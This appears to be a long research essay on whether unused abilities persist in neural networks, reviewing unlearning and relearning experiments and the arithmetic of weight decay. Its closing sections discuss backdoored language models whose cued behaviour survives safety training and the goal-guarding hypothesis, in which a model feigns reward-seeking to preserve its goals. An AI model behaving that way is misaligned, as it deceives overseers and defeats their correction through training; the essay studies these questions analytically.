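None of these studies tested how a whole network relearns in-context learning after it has faded. In the closest experiment, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested only the layer 2 and output weights, which they took from the end of the original run, long after in-context learning had faded. They trained networks on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve. A new network made little progress for a long time, but a network with the old weights copied in and held fixed learned quickly.

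That head start might come from the replacement strategy rather than from any trace of the old ability. To check, the researchers took the corresponding weights from a network trained only on data where in-context learning was useless. Weights taken between about 10 and 32 million sequences into that training helped, but later ones did not. So the replacement strategy can produce useful weights on its own, although here they eventually became too specialized. The original run's final weights still helped, perhaps because of its earlier period of in-context learning or because its training data were different.

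Another run in the same paper could provide a fairer comparison. It used the original data but prevented layer 1 from attending to the previous position. In-context learning never appeared, but the replacement strategy developed almost as usual. If layer 2 from this run gave a smaller head start than layer 2 from the original run, the difference would be real savings. Retraining both complete networks, with the restriction on layer 1 removed, would test the ability as a whole.

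Nguyen and Reddy's equations predict large savings if only the strength w has shrunk and attention still finds the matching example. Suppose training switches to items that never repeat, with 100 examples per sequence. A network whose attention starts unfocused needs about 250 units of time to learn to copy, where one unit is 1/η steps. Regrowing w from zero to 3 would take only about 22 units, for savings of roughly 0.9. But in their simulations of fading, the penalty also applied to the parameter that focuses attention. If that parameter had decayed too, most of the savings could be gone.

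In-context learning has also returned without deliberate retraining. When Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues added MLPs to their small transformer and used only five images per character, the ability faded and later reappeared as training continued on the same data. Without a comparison network, it is unclear whether the transformer recovered its old circuit or built a new one.

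## Forgotten training images that return

An image classifier can memorize the label of an unusual photograph, but the memory stops lowering the training loss once that photograph leaves the training set. Nothing has to replace the memory, so this is a purer case of disuse than ungrokking or the fading of in-context learning. Siddiqui and colleagues used this setup to measure how much of a memory remains after different attempts to remove it, some of which relied on weight penalties.

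They trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on the 50,000 small photographs of CIFAR-10. They then spent 100 epochs (passes through the training data) trying to remove the influence of 500 of those photographs, the forget set. To test relearning, they trained the model for 10 epochs on the other 49,500 photographs, sometimes mixing in 10 or 100 of the forgotten ones. They measured accuracy only on forgotten photographs that were never used for relearning.

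The comparison network started from the same random weights but was trained without the forget set. Its accuracy after the same relearning therefore shows how many of the forgotten photographs a classifier can label through general skill.

This measurement works only if general skill isn't enough to label the forget set correctly. When the forget set contained typical photographs, the comparison network labeled essentially all of them correctly, so there was nothing to detect. Randomly chosen photographs had the same problem, because most photographs in the dataset are typical. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore used published predictability scores to choose the 500 least predictable airplane photographs. The comparison network labeled slightly under half of these correctly.

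They repeated the experiment with atypical photographs from all ten classes. This was a useful check because, when every forgotten photograph shows an airplane, a network can raise its score just by answering "airplane" more often.

### Recovery without the forgotten images

Three removal methods seemed to work, bringing accuracy on the forget set down to around 50%, close to the comparison network. SCRUB trains the network to diverge from its old outputs on the forget set while keeping them elsewhere. Random relabeling gives each forgotten photograph a new random label at every step. Circuit Breakers, developed for language models, changes the network's internal response to the forgotten examples.

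After further training on the other photographs alone, accuracy on the forget set returned to nearly 100%, while the comparison network stayed just below 50%. The networks had therefore kept almost everything needed to label the forgotten photographs, even though their answers had suggested otherwise. The same happened with photographs from all ten classes.

One likely reason is that the removal methods moved the weights only a short way, in directions that still mattered for the remaining photographs. Suppose a method shifts the weights by some amount along a direction in which the loss on the remaining photographs has curvature h. Under gradient descent, t further steps shrink that shift to about

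e^(−ηht)

of its original size. If h is zero, the shift stays. If h is large, training on the remaining photographs pulls the weights back to where they were, and the old labels return as a by-product. This resembles the way pleiotropy preserves an unused gene, since the weights behind the forgotten labels were also serving photographs still in use.

Another of the team's tests is consistent with this explanation. When they replaced the remaining training photographs with ones that had not been used in training, forgotten labels returned somewhat less completely. The original weights had been fitted to the training photographs, so updates on those photographs should move the network more strongly back toward those weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Countering Relearning with Perception Revising Unlearning*, also found that a network can regain a forgotten class after updates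 on the remaining classes. In their analysis, unlearning had moved the boundary between classes but left the network's internal representation of the images mostly unchanged.

A common privacy test failed to detect the surviving memories. The test uses a network's loss on a photograph to predict whether that photograph was in the training set, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The test was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the comparison network, which had never been trained on the photographs, so SCRUB appeared to retain no more of them than that network did. Siddiqui and colleagues used a simple version of this test and note that a stronger one might do better.

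### Penalties, noise and a direct push

Without a penalty, 100 epochs of continued training on the remaining photographs did not remove the forget set at all. Adding either an L2 penalty (λ = 0.001) or an L1 penalty lowered accuracy on the forget set, and both resisted recovery better than SCRUB, random relabeling and Circuit Breakers.

Three other methods changed the weights once and then trained on the remaining photographs. One halved every weight, one set a random 20% of the weights to zero, and one added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight. Siddiqui and colleagues describe adding noise as much more resistant to recovery than earlier methods. They don't list halving or zeroing among either the resistant or the vulnerable methods.

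The last method trained on the remaining photographs while rewarding distance between the weights and their old values throughout training. It was about as resistant as the noise method.

The table shows accuracy on the forget set for the L2 penalty and the noise. "Before" is the accuracy right after removal, and "after" is the accuracy after 10 more epochs of training, without a penalty, on the remaining photographs.

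| Epochs of removal | L2, before | L2, after | Noise, before | Noise, after |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 43.5% | 61.1% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 49.0% | 61.7% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 52.8% | 61.4% |
| 30 | 77.8% | 93.6% | 53.3% | 60.7% |
| 50 | 60.0% | 82.2% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| 100 | 41.8% | 66.1% | 45.8% | 58.6% |

Accuracy before relearning greatly overstates how much memory the L2 penalty had removed. If general skill alone gives 50% accuracy and full memory gives 100%, the network's 60% after 50 epochs suggests that a fifth of the memory was left. Relearning brought accuracy back to 82%, which suggests that nearly two-thirds was left. After 100 epochs, the remaining memory was down to about a third and still falling, so a longer run might have removed more.

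The noise had most of its effect immediately, and 99 more epochs of training hardly changed the result. By the same rough measure, just under a fifth of the memory remained. However, the difference between 66% and 59% is not very reliable. Each result comes from a single run, and the percentages are consistent with a test on only 400 photographs.

Some of the recovery after noise may come from the network becoming a better classifier, rather than from memory. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs rose from 86.0% to 89.6% during relearning, and a better classifier should also label more of the forgotten photographs correctly. It is unclear why test accuracy rose so much in 10 epochs when the previous 99 epochs of apparently similar training had added only 1.5 points.

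Adding noise and then retraining resembles mutation followed by selection, because training repairs only what helps with the remaining photographs. The noise was also large. Its standard deviation of 0.02 is about the typical size of a random starting weight in the network's widest layers, under a common initialization method.

### The price in accuracy

The methods that best resisted recovery also had the lowest test accuracy. The original network labeled close to 94% of test photographs correctly. After 100 epochs with the L2 penalty, accuracy was 88.2%, but it rose to 92.8% after relearning without the penalty. The noisy network did better on the forget set, but its test accuracy after relearning was 89.6%, about three points lower than the L2 network's.

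The team found a similar trade-off on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs.

| Network | Forget set, before relearning | Forget set, after | Test accuracy, after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Never saw the forget set | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Noise | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
| Pushed away from old weights | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

The noisy network was a slightly worse classifier than the comparison network but scored 15 percentage points higher on the forgotten photographs, so general skill cannot explain what remained after noise here. The pushed network looked almost as bad as SCRUB before relearning but turned out much better, so accuracy straight after removal can mislead in either direction. The percentages are out of 77 photographs, so the five-point gap between noise and pushing is about four photographs.

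### How so weak a penalty worked

The success of the L2 penalty is surprising at first, because the learning rate during removal was only 0.00001. One hundred epochs on 49,500 photographs, in batches of 128, make about 38,700 steps. Decoupled decay with λ = 0.001 would shrink an idle weight over that time by

0.00001 × 0.001 × 38,700 ≈ 0.0004

or 0.04%. That could hardly erase anything, and training without a penalty had already failed.

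Coupled decay would explain the result. Siddiqui and colleagues say they pretrained with Adam but don't specify how the penalty entered its updates. In PyTorch, a widely used software library, Adam uses coupled decay, an L2 penalty, by default. If the removal runs did too, the penalty could move an idle weight toward zero by about 0.00001 per step. Over 38,700 steps, this would add up to nearly 0.4, far more than the size of most weights.

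Truly idle weights of 0.02 would then almost vanish within about 10 epochs, but the memory took much longer to fade. The weights involved were probably not idle, since other photographs also used them. Suppose those photographs produced fluctuating gradients with a typical size of 0.0001. Adam would then divide the penalty's contribution by 0.0001 instead of by its own much smaller size, and each step would shrink the weight by

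0.00001 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 0.0001

of its value. The half-life would be about 6,900 steps, or 18 epochs, which is roughly the pace in the table. The gradient size is a guess, but it shows that coupled decay can produce the observed timing, while decoupled decay is too slow by a factor of thousands.

Coupling therefore limits what this experiment can show about weight decay in general. The experiment also cannot show whether L1 deletes memories that an ordinary L2 penalty would only shrink, because with Adam both penalties subtract nearly the same amount from idle weights at each step.

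### Distance from the old weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict recovery without a relearning test. The simplest candidate was the distance between the old weights and the new ones:

distance = √(Σ(new w − old w)²)

SCRUB, random relabeling and Circuit Breakers moved the weights only a little. The L1 and L2 penalties moved them further, and noise and direct pushing moved them furthest. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to 11 million weights moves them a distance of about 66 by itself. Networks that were further from their old weights generally recovered less.

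The other candidate was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the networks that lie between the old one and the new one. Researchers mix the two sets of weights in varying proportions:

w = (1 − m) · old w + m · new w

They then measure accuracy as m goes from 0 to 1. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected and probably belong to the same broad solution. If it collapses in between, a barrier separates them. The path from the original network to SCRUB's had no barrier, but the paths to the comparison network and to the networks trained with L1 and L2 penalties did.

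The distance the weights moved predicted resistance to recovery better than connectivity did. To test connectivity directly, the team trained networks to have a high loss at the midpoint of the path. This created a larger barrier than the other methods did, but the weights moved relatively little, and the networks resisted recovery less well than those trained with added noise or a direct push. But on CIFAR-100, networks trained this way were considerably more resistant, so a barrier may be useful in some settings.

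Pushing the weights away on purpose made recovery harder, so the evidence for distance is more than a correlation. Pushing also helped when applied after SCRUB or Circuit Breakers. A method developed to stop language models from relearning added no resistance here. But pushing needs careful tuning. When the researchers reused their earlier settings on ResNet-34, a network with about twice as many weights, the pushed network became vulnerable, while the L2 penalty still worked well.

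Moving a network's weights a large distance doesn't prove that a memory is gone. Halving every weight moves the network by 50% of the norm of its weights, slightly farther than zeroing a random fifth of them, which moves it by about 45%. But halving keeps the weights' relative sizes and signs exactly the same. Because ResNet-18 normalizes its signals after each convolution, its main operation, the halved network would give nearly the same answers as before once the normalization had adjusted, but with less confidence. Any removal of the memory would have to come from the training that follows.

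Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, would be an even clearer counterexample. It would move the weights a long way and usually create a barrier on the path between the two networks, but it wouldn't change any of the network's answers. Distance is therefore useful for comparing methods that weren't designed to exploit it, and a short distance is a good warning sign that the memory may remain. Establishing deletion still requires trying to bring the memory back.

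### Combining decay with noise

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, published a method in April 2026 that applies decay and noise at every step. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, its update was

new w = 0.9999 · w + 0.0001 · r − η · gradient

where r is a random number drawn from the distribution used for starting weights, and the gradient comes from the data to be kept. Optionally, the method also trains the network to do worse on the forget set, but this usually added little.

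The images to be forgotten were chosen at random from datasets hard enough that general skill couldn't label most of them. In one test, an image transformer had to forget half of CIFAR-100. A network retrained without those images labeled 49.7% of them correctly. Continued training on the other half left accuracy on the forgotten images at 91.8%, while decay with noise reduced it to 52.3%. Test accuracy after decay with noise was 50.5%, almost the same as the retrained network's. The 91.8% result agrees with the earlier finding that disuse without a penalty removes little.

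Tran and Woo also measured how fast the networks relearned the forgotten images. They trained each network on the forget set for 100 epochs and added up the share of images it still got wrong after each epoch. A higher total means slower relearning. The last column shows the savings for one comparison, calculated from their figures with the retrained network as the baseline.

| Method | Relearning score | Savings |
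|---|---:|---:|
| Retrained without the forget set | 44.91 | 0 |
| Random relabeling | 30.82 | 0.31 |
| SCRUB | 8.37 | 0.81 |
| Continued training without the forget set | 4.32 | 0.90 |

Networks treated with decay and noise generally had high scores too, though the retrained network had the highest in nearly every setting. A damaged network may learn everything slowly, so a high score isn't always evidence of deletion. Tran and Woo designed their method partly to make the forget set harder to optimize. Training the same networks on new images of similar difficulty would show whether the delay is specific to the forgotten images.

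The method relies mostly on decay. Multiplying a weight by 0.9999 at each step gives it a half-life of about 6,900 steps. If the CIFAR-100 run lasted 100 epochs, as runs of most competing methods did, a weight that nothing else changed would shrink to about 14% of its original size. This is decoupled decay, but it shrinks weights 10,000 times faster per step than decoupled decay would at the settings Siddiqui and colleagues used.

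Tran and Woo argue that repeating their update turns trained weights back into something like random starting weights. That would be right if r stayed the same throughout, but their algorithm draws a new r at every step, so the draws largely cancel. With s as the typical size of a starting weight, the variance of the noise settles at

0.0001² · s² / (1 − 0.9999²) ≈ s²/20,000

so the noise reaches only about 0.7% of the size of a starting weight. Random variation in the training gradients probably scrambles the weights more than the added noise does. The method may therefore shrink old memories more than it overwrites them.

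Its main weakness, that adding decay and noise did not slow relearning with Adam, is consistent with this. Tran and Woo used ordinary gradient descent for relearning in the classification tests, but they used Adam for Stable Diffusion, an image generator they had trained to stop producing nude images. In the Stable Diffusion tests, the scores were slightly lower with decay and noise than without, at 524 against 538 for one removal method and 525 against 530 for another. In the two-weight circuit, too, shrinking the weights delayed regrowth under gradient descent but made little difference under Adam.

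## Language model abilities that further training stops rewarding

Fine-tuning often leaves a language model with abilities that the new examples never use. These abilities are comparable to the photographs left out of the classifier's training set. Nobody has a complete list of what a large model could do before fine-tuning, so Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, mostly studied small networks whose abilities they had chosen.

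### A thin change over an old ability

Their main network, a transformer with about 3 million weights, learned several tasks on strings of letters, including counting how often a given letter appeared. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples asked for the letter a and only 0.1% for b. The researchers then fine-tuned the network for 10,000 steps to count only b. In some runs, every fine-tuning string contained one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting a as before and adding one.

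After this fine-tuning, the network gave wrong answers when asked to count a. To see whether it still computed that count internally, Jain and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear readout, on each layer's output. The probe could recover the count about as well as in the original network, except when fine-tuning used the larger of two learning rates and the network had barely been trained to count b beforehand.

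Jain and colleagues also deleted the neurons whose removal should most improve the counting of a. In networks fine-tuned at the smaller learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 of the roughly 10,000 neurons (by the paper's definition of a neuron) restored the ability to count a and made the network worse at counting b. Fine-tuning had apparently left the circuit for counting a in place and added a small correction on top, which they call a wrapper.

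When retrained to count a, networks that had practiced b during pretraining recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had hardly seen b needed about 3,000. A comparison network that had first learned to count b instead of a needed 4,500 steps and succeeded only at the larger learning rate. Savings were therefore between 0.78 and 0.98 for the networks that had practiced b but only about 0.33 for those that had hardly seen it, so fine-tuning had done some damage where the network had to learn to count b almost from nothing. Training a network to give wrong answers about a did not remove the ability to count it either, and the ability came back about as quickly.

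Weight decay could do little in these runs, since even a λ of 0.1 would have shrunk an idle weight by at most 1%.

The team repeated the test with language models of 91 million weights that wrote short children's stories with requested features, such as a plot twist. They fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing twists, then retrained them on stories with twists. The table shows the share of generated stories that contained a twist, for the larger fine-tuning learning rate.

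| Fine-tuning against twists | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 | After 3,000 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Twist stories left out | 44% | 81% | 81% | 82% |
| Also, twist requests added to stories without twists | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Also, requests for foreshadowing relabeled as twists | 31% | 88% | 50% | 75% |
| Comparison model, pretrained without twists | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

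In the first row, the ability merely went unused, and it still worked much of the time. The other rows are harder to interpret because nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth. If each comes from 16 stories, the gap between 56% and 31% after 30 steps is nine stories against five. The loss on twist stories is better evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the comparison model never reached.

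### Matching answers, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment close to the arithmetic example that began the comparison between evolution and training. One model learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Another, which they call the oracle, learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text replacing the multiplication and division problems. They then trained the first model to reproduce the oracle's outputs on all four kinds of problem, until the two gave almost identical answers.

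Both models then trained for 500 steps on multiplication and division. The model that had once known these operations learned them much faster than the oracle did. A new network that had learned to imitate the oracle from random starting weights learned them about as slowly as the oracle. Models of 100 million weights that had learned English and Korean, and then had to lose the Korean, gave the same result. Training a model's outputs to match even a perfect target had left the old head start in its weights.

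Training a new network from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging an existing one. They first trained it to suppress the unwanted ability, then changed every weight to

new w = (1 − α) · w + 0.1 · α · r

where r is a random starting weight and α sets the amount of damage. Finally they trained the damaged network to imitate the undamaged one, which no longer displayed the unwanted ability. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained without the unwanted material, for 60 to 80% of the computing cost.

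They report that shrinking the weights without adding noise can also work, probably because the repair that follows rebuilds only what the imitation requires. This shrinking was far more drastic than ordinary weight decay. With α = 0.6, every weight loses 60% of its size at once. Decoupled decay would take about 9 million steps to shrink the weights that much at a learning rate of 0.00001 and a λ of 0.01.

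### Knowledge that removal methods hide

Much recent work on larger models concerns unlearning dangerous or private knowledge. The review *SoK* (2025) concludes that current methods tend to suppress knowledge instead of erasing it, and that it can reappear after harmless fine-tuning. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which retraining recovered more than 88% of the supposedly removed knowledge, and still calls the mechanism poorly understood.

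In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) propose one mechanism. They made Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion weights forget facts about famous people. They then multiplied each neuron's activity by the gradient of the correct answer's probability with respect to that activity. The result is positive if the neuron pushes the model toward the correct answer and negative if it pushes the model away.

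Most of the unlearning methods tested increased the negative influences by more than they reduced the positive ones, which should shrink if a fact is erased. The neurons that carried the fact still contributed to the right answer, but other neurons had begun to cancel their contribution. This is the same kind of wrapper as in the letter-counting network, in models about a thousand times larger.

The researchers then trained the models further and tested them on questions about the forgotten facts that every model had been getting wrong. After 1,000 general instruction examples unrelated to those facts, the Llama models answered 14 to 33% correctly, depending on the unlearning method, and the Qwen models 18 to 64%. More random answers could explain most of these gains, since guessing would score about 33%. Training instead on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised the Llama models' accuracy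 on the rest to between 18 and 68%, and with four of the six standard methods they scored well above guessing.

Yang and colleagues also tested their own method, which penalizes any growth in the negative influences. After the same retraining, Llama's accuracy was only 15%, and positive influence had fallen in every layer. The fall in positive influence is the better sign of removal, because a model that had never learned the facts would get about a third of them right by guessing. A score of 15% therefore doesn't by itself show that the facts are gone.

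Suppressing an ability also makes it harder to remove. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning leaves harmful circuits dormant, and that training cannot then remove them because no gradient reaches them. The paper's method trains a copy of the model to reactivate the unwanted ability, computes the removal gradients in that copy, and applies them to the original. It skips any weight where the update would harm abilities the model should keep.

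This method resisted relearning better than an earlier one, by 40% according to the paper, in models with 14 million to about 1 billion weights. The selective updates accounted for most of the improvement, while the active copy helped in most tests. So the results support the idea about dormant circuits less strongly than the overall improvement might suggest.

Sondej and colleagues found that changing the first layer of each MLP worked best. They think this is because that layer can switch a neuron off completely, after which training can no longer update the neuron's weights. If so, some of the resistance to relearning may come from old weights that are still there but that gradient descent cannot restart, just as it cannot restart the two-weight circuit that L1 sets to exactly zero. An ability that is dormant in this way would look erased in a relearning test, but changing the weights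 directly might revive it. Sondej and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't settle whether the method removes abilities or only makes them harder to recover.

### Stronger decay during pretraining

Pretraining lasts longer than fine-tuning and uses a higher learning rate, so weight decay can have a larger effect. Han and colleagues pretrained Llama-2 models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights and OLMo-2 models with 1.5 billion, with weight decay λ from 0 to 10. They measured adaptability as performance after fine-tuning on each of 12 tasks, including step-by-step reasoning, common sense and refusing harmful requests.

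The best λ for reasoning was 1.0 in models pretrained on 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per weight and 0.3 in a model pretrained on 140 tokens per weight. Han and colleagues show the gains only in charts, but they list what the longer-trained model lost in exchange.

| Decay λ in pretraining | Loss on new text | Accuracy on five benchmarks before fine-tuning |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 2.609 | 61% |
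| 0.3 | 2.621 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.706 | 56% |

Both models with stronger weight decay overtook the first one after fine-tuning on reasoning. The advantage held when the researchers varied the learning rate, batch size and weight decay used in fine-tuning.

Adaptability is weak evidence about whether old dispositions survive, because a model could learn new tasks easily either because its old features are gone or because they are intact and easy to reuse. Han and colleagues measured how fine-tuning on reasoning changed accuracy on the five benchmarks. The more adaptable models sometimes lost more of their earlier accuracy, though they still tended to finish with higher scores. These are measurements of output, and nobody retrained the models on what they had lost. Such a test would need a separate comparison model for each λ. Otherwise, general adaptability could be mistaken for savings, the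 faster relearning of something learned before.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested forgetting more directly by inserting benchmark questions into the pretraining text of a model with 124 million weights, some of them 144 times, and then continuing training on ordinary text. After about 12 billion more tokens, the model did no better on those questions than on ones it had never seen. In a model with 7 billion weights, four repetitions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, and 25,000 more training steps removed 87% of that gain.

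Stronger weight decay made the smaller model forget sooner. But in every run, forgetting was faster than decay alone could explain, and it also happened without decay. When the model kept training on the same 100 million tokens instead of new text, forgetting stopped before it was complete. Fine-tuning often makes several passes through a fixed set of examples, so it may erase less than the same number of pretraining steps would.

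Bordt and colleagues also calculated how much of each early update remains in the final weights after decay. They infer that OLMo-7B has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training, and Llama 3 405B the data from the first 10%, assuming a λ of 0.1. This estimate covers individual examples that never recur, not abilities that later text keeps rewarding. An early update also influenced the updates that followed, even if decay has since removed it. They did not run a relearning test either, so a trace too weak to affect the models' answers could have survived.

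### Behavior that nothing triggers

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that language models trained to behave differently when a certain cue appeared could keep that behavior through safety training that never presented the cue. The arithmetic of gradients makes this unsurprising. Suppose one part of the model computes a number g, which is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise, and the behavior adds g · b to the output. The gradient on b is then

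∂L/∂b = g · ∂L/∂(output)

Without the cue, g is zero, so the gradient on b is also zero, whatever the safety examples contain. Only weight decay, noise or changes to shared weights can then affect the behavior, as with any idle circuit.

In a real model, g may not be exactly zero. If it is 0.01 on ordinary examples, the gradient on b is 1% of its usual size, and plain gradient descent would correct the behavior very slowly. Adam might correct it faster, unless larger gradients from other tasks outweigh the small one.

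### Could decay remove a hidden disposition?

In online discussions, some people who work on AI alignment have suggested weight decay as a partial remedy for such behavior, since removing it would not raise the training loss. Others have extended the argument to goals. A model might behave well in training only because this serves some unrelated goal. If a simpler goal would produce the same behavior with smaller weights, decay should favor the simpler goal. The simplest might be to pursue what training rewards for its own sake, so a model that pretended to have this goal for long enough could come to have it.

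The argument about goals applies equally to good dispositions. A model with exactly the values its developers wanted could drift toward cruder ones that earn the same reward. Jain and colleagues raise a related concern that doesn't depend on weight decay. If safety training only adds a wrapper, developers may accidentally remove it when they fine-tune the model on something unrelated.

A harmful disposition may not have a circuit of its own, so weight decay may not remove it. For example, a model could check whether it is still in training by using general circuits that serve many other purposes. Training would then maintain most of the weights involved, much as natural selection can preserve a pleiotropic gene because of its effects on other traits.

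Joe Carlsmith's *The goal-guarding hypothesis* examines another way a goal could survive training. In what Carlsmith calls the classic story, which he says people offer most often, a model has a goal that extends beyond the current training episode. It seeks reward during training so that the goal will survive and the model, or another AI, will have the power to pursue it later. The hypothesis is that the goals that survive this process are ones the model would want promoted.

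If the story is right, the goal is still in use, because it motivates behavior that training rewards. Weight decay could remove it only by favoring a replacement that needs smaller weights, as it favored rotation over memorization in modular addition. For that to happen, a simpler goal would have to produce the same behavior, training would have to be able to reach it, and decay would need enough time to have an effect.

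The time available for decay is the easiest of these to check. The table shows the results of applying the decay formula to training runs with the dataset sizes and settings that Han and colleagues list, allowing for the rise and fall of the learning rate. The fine-tuning runs make three passes through the data. The λ of 0.1 in the first two rows is an assumption.

| Training run | Steps | Peak learning rate | Decay λ | Idle weight remaining |
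|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning, 54,484 reasoning problems | 2,600 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| Fine-tuning, 395,000 math problems | 18,500 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 99.1% |
| The same problems, most extreme settings tried | 37,000 | 0.00006 | 1 | 33% |
| Pretraining, 30 billion tokens | 14,300 | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 73% |
| Pretraining, 30 billion tokens | 14,300 | 0.0004 | 1 | 4% |

In ordinary fine-tuning, decoupled decay does almost nothing to an idle disposition, wanted or unwanted. Even the most extreme fine-tuning run leaves each idle weight at a third of its original size, and the weights keep their relative sizes. Decay could more plausibly erase a disposition during pretraining with a large λ, but only one that appears early and then goes unused for most of the run. A disposition that a model acquires during fine-tuning never goes through that long period of disuse. Coupled decay under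 Adam could act much faster, as it probably did in the image experiments, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which uses decoupled decay.

Gradients and noise can change a model's behavior long before weight decay does. A wanted disposition is lost for practical purposes once it stops affecting what the model does, even if it remains dormant in the weights, but an unwanted one is safely gone only if later training cannot easily restore it. In most of the fine-tuning and unlearning experiments, it was easy to change the output but hard to erase the ability behind it. Developers could therefore lose a model's good habits through routine fine-tuning while its bad ones remain recoverable.
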